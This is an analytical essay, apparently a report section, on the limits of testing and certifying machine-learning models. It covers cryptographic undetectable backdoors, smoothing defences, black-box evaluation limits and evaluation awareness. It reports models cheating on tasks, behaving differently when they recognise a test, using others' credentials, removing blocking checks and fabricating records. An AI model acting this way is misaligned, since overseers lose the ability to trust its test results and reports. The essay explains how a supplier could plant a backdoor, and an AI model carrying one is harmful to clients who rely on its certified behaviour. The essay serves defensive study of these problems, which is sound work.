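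Straight-line classifiers in the plane are certifiable when $U(x)$ is a diamond, the set of points whose two coordinates differ from those of $x$ by at most 1 in total. If a line separates any part of the diamond from its centre, it also separates a corner. The tester therefore queries each example and the four corners of its diamond, and counts the examples for which any of the five labels is wrong. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 examples and 3,690 queries are enough to estimate the robust loss to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence.

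The five points form a witness set, which is a set of points whose labels reveal, for every model in the class, whether any allowed change alters the label of $x$. To check whether a finite witness set exists, one can list the parts of $U(x)$ that some model in the class separates from the rest, and keep only those that contain no smaller such part. If finitely many remain, one query in each is enough. For the diamond, the remaining parts are the corners.

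Even here the number of queries grows with the size of the input. With $d$ coordinates the diamond has $2d$ corners, so a standard ImageNet photograph would take 301,057 queries, about three times as many as a smoothing certificate that uses 100,000 noisy copies. The result would also hold only for a linear model, and image networks are not linear.

If $U(x)$ is a disc of radius 1 instead of a diamond, the same straight-line classifiers are no longer certifiable, because a line can cut a thin sliver off the disc at any point of its edge. After 100 evenly spaced queries along the edge, a sliver 0.0005 deep still fits between two of them, and any finite number of queries leaves room for some sliver. If the only data point is a correctly labelled example at the centre of the disc, the tester cannot tell whether the robust loss is 0 or 1.

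Ashtiani and colleagues prove this only for deterministic testers, but the argument extends to randomized ones. For any fixed outcome of its coin tosses, a tester limited to $q$ queries has fewer than $2^q$ possible query points. Two parallel lines, one just inside the edge of the disc and one just outside, can be so close together that for almost every direction none of these points lies between them. The tester then receives the same answers for both lines, although only one of them cuts the disc.

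Tolerant certification avoids this problem by requiring only that the tester's estimate lie between the robust loss at radius 1 and the robust loss at radius $1+\gamma$, give or take the chosen margin. The tester can then query the corners of a regular polygon that is inscribed in the circle of radius $1+\gamma$ and contains the disc of radius 1. A line that cuts the inner disc must separate at least one corner from the centre, and any corner labelled differently from the centre is a real adversarial example within the outer circle. A tolerance of 1% requires 23 corners, and a tolerance of 0.01% requires 223. However, the number of corners needed grows exponentially with the dimension.

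Tolerance does not help with another simple class, in which each model gives label 1 to a single point and label 0 to all others. However many points the tester queries, the point labelled 1 could still be an unqueried one inside the small disc or one outside the large disc. This class is at least as simple as straight-line classifiers by VC dimension, the usual measure of complexity, but certification fails because the exception can be arbitrarily small.

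The same limit applies to some attackers. Ashtiani and colleagues show that if a fixed list of queries finds an adversarial example whenever one exists, that list is also a witness set. Where no finite witness set exists, no attacker using a fixed, finite list can always succeed. But an attacker does not have to succeed every time, and one who helped build the model may not need to search.

### A backdoor that queries cannot reveal

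In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company builds in a backdoor, a hidden way to change the classifier's answer. It can then charge applicants to tell them how to adjust the last digits of the amount they request so that the bank approves the loan.

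The backdoor uses a digital signature, which works with two keys. The holder of the secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check whether a signature is valid. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed messages.

The company starts from an ordinary model $h$ and treats each input as three parts: most of the input $w$, one bit $b$, and a string $s$ as long as a signature. The backdoored model is

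$$\tilde h(w,b,s) = \begin{cases} \text{the label that } b \text{ encodes} & \text{if } s \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,b),\\ h(w,b,s) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

To change the label of an input, the company sets $b$ to the label it wants, signs $(w,b)$ and writes the signature into $s$. In a photograph, $b$ and $s$ could be the lowest bits of some pixel values. A common signature scheme produces 512-bit signatures, so the company would change at most 513 of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet photograph, each by one brightness level. The $\ell_2$ norm of this change is at most 0.09, far below the radius of 0.5 that researchers often use for certificates.

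The two models differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. A tester who found such an input without the secret key would have forged a signature, so no efficient tester can tell $\tilde h$ from $h$ by sending queries. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the signature's length. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Nearly all of modern cryptography rests on the same assumption.

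Now suppose that $h$ is perfectly robust. Every input to $\tilde h$ has an adversarial example nearby, but an efficient tester will reach the same verdict on both models, except with negligible probability. A tester who certifies the robust model will therefore also certify the backdoored one. The tester can avoid false certificates only by certifying neither model.

Unlike a point in the plane, a digital photograph has only finitely many possible versions within any radius, so a tester with unlimited time could query them all. The backdoor escapes detection because there are too many versions to query in the time any real tester has.

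The backdoor also remains secret if the bank catches one customer using it. The altered application would prove that something is wrong with the classifier, but it would not help anyone construct another such application. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

### Removing the effect of a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest averaging the model's output over random noise, as in randomised smoothing. Let the output be a number between −1 and 1, and let $g$ be its average under Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. For any model, however maliciously designed,

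$$|g(x)-g(x')| \;\le\; \frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

A change of norm $\sigma/10$ can therefore move the averaged output by at most 0.38. The printed proof leaves out a term, but the inequality is true, because the total variation distance between the two noise distributions gives a stronger bound, with 0.80 in place of $e\sqrt2 \approx 3.84$. Under the stronger bound, the same change can move the output by at most 0.08.

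In the photograph example, a change of norm 0.09 is small compared with noise of $\sigma=0.25$. If the smoothed model labels 90% of noisy copies of the original photograph "benign", it will give the same label to at least 82% of noisy copies of the altered one. The clinic gets this protection without learning whether the model has a backdoor.

The averaged model also has to be accurate. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that averaging adds at most $2K\sigma\sqrt d$ to the mean error if the inputs are spread evenly over some region and the true answer changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance. For an ImageNet photograph and $\sigma=0.25$, this bound is $194K$, so it is useful only if the true answer changes very slowly. The robustness guarantee does not depend on these assumptions, and the clinic can check accuracy without them by testing the averaged model on its own labelled photographs.

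A more serious limit of smoothing is that the user must know roughly how large the backdoor's changes are. A supplier who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses larger changes and encodes the signature with an error-correcting code, so that the signature survives the noise. The user can add more noise, but too much will leave the model unable to classify ordinary inputs. In the bank's case, nobody would notice a change to the last digits of a loan amount, but a much larger change might also look normal.

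### When the weights do not help either

A tester who could read the weights of the signature model might notice the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give a second construction for a simpler kind of model, in which even the weights reveal nothing to an efficient tester. This model computes many features of the form

$$\cos\big(2\pi(r\cdot x + c)\big),$$

where $r$ is a random vector and $c$ a random number, and takes the sign of a weighted sum of the features.

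An honest supplier draws each $r$ from a Gaussian distribution, while a dishonest one picks a secret vector $k$ and draws each $r$ from a distribution that looks Gaussian but makes $r\cdot k$ almost exactly a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to an input shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses the sign of every feature and so changes the label. Telling the two distributions apart is at least as hard as certain lattice problems, on which much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies.

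The supplier can plant this backdoor while using the client's own data and faithfully running the prescribed training algorithm, because it falsifies only the random numbers. A client who checks the training must therefore also check the source of randomness. But the backdoor is replicable, because subtracting an original input from its altered version reveals $k$.

These results also limit verifiers that compute bounds from a model's weights. A verifier that never gives a false certificate cannot certify the backdoored model at radii larger than the length of $k$. If it is also efficient, then at those radii it can certify almost no models trained the same way without a backdoor, because otherwise its results would distinguish them from backdoored models.

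The construction is still far from covering the large networks in commercial use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof covers only single-layer networks with weights from a known random distribution, and nobody can write down the distribution of a pre-trained model's weights. Later work covers more general networks by using indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs that is still impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that even the honest models in that work have to contain scrambled circuits. It studies backdoors in deep networks that would stay hidden from a tester with the weights and unlimited computing power.

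Further training may not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a supplier can replace any network with three copies of itself and a majority vote. A small change to any single weight affects at most one copy and does not change the output. The gradient is therefore zero everywhere, so standard training never changes the weights. However, a client with access to the weights could notice the three copies.

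### Failures that are rare in testing and common in use

A model can also have a harmful trigger that nobody planted. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car that was tested mostly in dry weather and then sold to someone who drives only in snow. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of trigger inputs in testing and $\delta$ their share in use. $L$ is the difference between the model's average loss on trigger inputs and on all others, and $m$ is the number of test inputs, drawn at random. Whatever method the tester uses to estimate the average loss in use, the expected error can be at least

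$$\frac{\delta L}{4}\,(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

A safe model and one that fails on triggers can give the same answers on all other inputs. With probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, the test contains no trigger and the tester sees the same results for both. Their average losses in use differ by at least $\delta L$, so any single estimate has an average error of at least $\delta L/2$ across the two models. This argument gives a lower bound on the error twice as large as Srivastava's.

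Suppose triggers make up one in a million test prompts but 10% of prompts in use, and the model fails on every trigger and on nothing else. After 3,000 test prompts, the tester's expected error for at least one of the two models is at least 2.5 percentage points by Srivastava's formula and at least 5 by the stronger formula. To have a 95% chance of including a trigger, the tester needs about $\ln(20)/\varepsilon$ prompts, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of test prompts that are triggers. Here, that is about three million prompts.

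The failure-rate certificates remain valid because they cover only the distribution that the test prompts came from. The Hellinger certificate also remains valid. Raising an input's frequency from one in a million to 10% shifts the distribution by a Hellinger distance of at least 0.23, so a certificate for a larger distance allows for this trigger. But the tester has to choose the distance without having seen the trigger.

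Srivastava makes two further claims, about testers who can choose their queries:

| Tester | Proven limit | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Passive: draws $m$ test inputs at random | Expected error of at least $(\delta L/4)(1-\varepsilon)^m$ | Triggers have probability $\varepsilon$ in testing and $\delta$ in use |
| Adaptive: chooses each query after seeing earlier answers | Expected error of at least $(\varepsilon L/4)(1-m\varepsilon)$ | A random rule decides which inputs are triggers |
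| Efficient, with any choice of queries | Almost no better than guessing whether the model is safe | Someone in use has a secret that the tester lacks |

The adaptive limit is much weaker than the passive one because it contains $\varepsilon$ in place of $\delta$. The trigger rule is random, so every query has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of hitting a trigger, and choosing queries cleverly does not help. But inputs in use also have that chance, so triggers are on average no more common in use than in testing. For a one-in-a-million trigger, the proven error is at most 0.000025 percentage points. The theorem shows that the trigger is hard to find, but not that the tester will badly misjudge the risk.

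For the third claim, each input is a pair $(x,\pi)$, and the model fails if $F(\pi)=x$ for a secret one-way function $F$. Someone with a trapdoor (extra information that makes $F$ easy to invert) can turn every $x$ into a trigger, so $\delta$ can be 1. The claim requires that the tester cannot compute $F$, because otherwise the tester could choose any $\pi$, compute $x=F(\pi)$ and query the pair. But if the tester knows nothing about $F$, a long secret password in the prompt would work just as well without cryptography. The signature backdoor is stronger because even a tester who has the public key and the model's code cannot find a trigger.

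### How much the worst cases matter

Srivastava acknowledges that all these limits come from models built to be hard to test, and that ordinary trained models may not behave this way. The weight of this objection depends on who might have built the model. If the supplier may be dishonest, the worst case is the relevant one, because a dishonest supplier would choose it. No number of successful queries to the base model can then rule out a signature backdoor.

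If the supplier is honest, triggers are more likely to be things people can think of, such as snow, a new camera or a rare skin condition. A tester can collect examples of these and test them separately, which is far more effective than waiting for them to turn up in a random sample. The theorems show only that the tester can never be sure the list of triggers is complete.

However, testers cannot easily avoid one natural trigger, which is the test itself. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently in use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 language models 746 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. Within each closed model family, the newest model did best. These results measure how well models recognise tests when asked. In ordinary work,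 models may not consider the question or act on the answer.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 could complete a task by cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. These results come from a single task, and the post calls them very tentative. If they hold, a failure rate certified on prompts with that line would be correct for those prompts but only about a fifth of the rate for the same task without it.

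Models can also do worse in a test than in real use. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with similar situations from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. References to being in a test appeared in the models' written reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

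The models' success depended on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded in 61.3% of runs when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen matched the test and real cases only approximately, so part of the gap between the two may have other causes. Still, a user who wanted to correct a test result for this effect would not know whether to raise or lower it.

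These figures do not fit Srivastava's model of a rare trigger very well. The trigger here would be an input that the model takes for real use. If models failed to recognise even a sixth of test runs as tests, a set of 100 runs would almost certainly include some that the model took for real use. The tester would have seen the behaviour that matters, but would not know which runs showed it or how much weight to give them. The model's written reasoning is not a reliable way to sort the runs, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

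Other evidence suggests that the effect is often small. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap of more than 1%. The compliance gap is the difference in how often a model went along with requests when it believed the setting had changed. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, which found that mentioning a test has little effect on what models do. *Value Leakage* (2026) tested whether models' own values bias their answers, and found that the bias shrank greatly when the prompt said it was part of an evaluation. The paper argues that the models probably did not recognise the unlabelled version as a test, because otherwise the label would have made no difference.

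These results show that recognising a test can change some models' behaviour a great deal on some tasks, but they don't show that it usually does. This uncertainty is already affecting practice. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

### What access to weights or real use could add

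A tester with access to the weights can try to switch off a model's recognition that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* cites several studies in which researchers strengthened or removed the patterns of internal activity that represent this recognition, and the models' safety-related behaviour changed. The tester can then compare the same model's behaviour on the same prompts with and without recognition, which is impossible with queries alone. This comparison provides experimental evidence rather than proof, because the change may leave some recognition in place or affect other behaviour.

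Srivastava proposes a probe that reads a model's internal state and flags trigger inputs. According to the theorem, even a perfect probe needs about 39,500 inputs from testing and as many from use to estimate the average loss in use to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. This number does not depend on how rare triggers are in testing. That cannot be right, because the method has to measure the model's loss on triggers, which the tester cannot do if the test data contain almost none. A tester who can judge the model's answers in real use does not need a probe to estimate the average loss, since a simple average over 738 of those answers is just as precise. A probe would be more useful for flagging suspicious inputs when judging every answer is impractical.

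Automated auditors can search for failures more actively. Infobae reports that OpenAI gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to look for misbehaviour, and that these agents found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records. These findings prove that such failures can happen. However, as РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* explains, the results depend on the auditors' access and resources and do not show how common the failures are in actual use.

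The clinic can estimate how often the model fails in use by checking a random sample of its answers to real patients. In the earlier example, in which triggers made up one in a million test prompts but 10% of prompts in use, a sample of 29 real prompts would have a 95% chance of including a trigger. Testing would take about three million prompts for the same chance. A Clopper–Pearson limit computed from the real sample applies directly to the distribution of prompts in use.

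Such monitoring, however, finds failures only after patients have received the answers, and a random sample will almost certainly miss a backdoor that someone uses a few times a year. Models may also detect when nobody is checking. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's warning that its models may understand how it monitors them better than its researchers believe. The clinic can reduce this risk by recording every answer and only then choosing which to check, so that nothing in a prompt reveals whether the answer will be checked.
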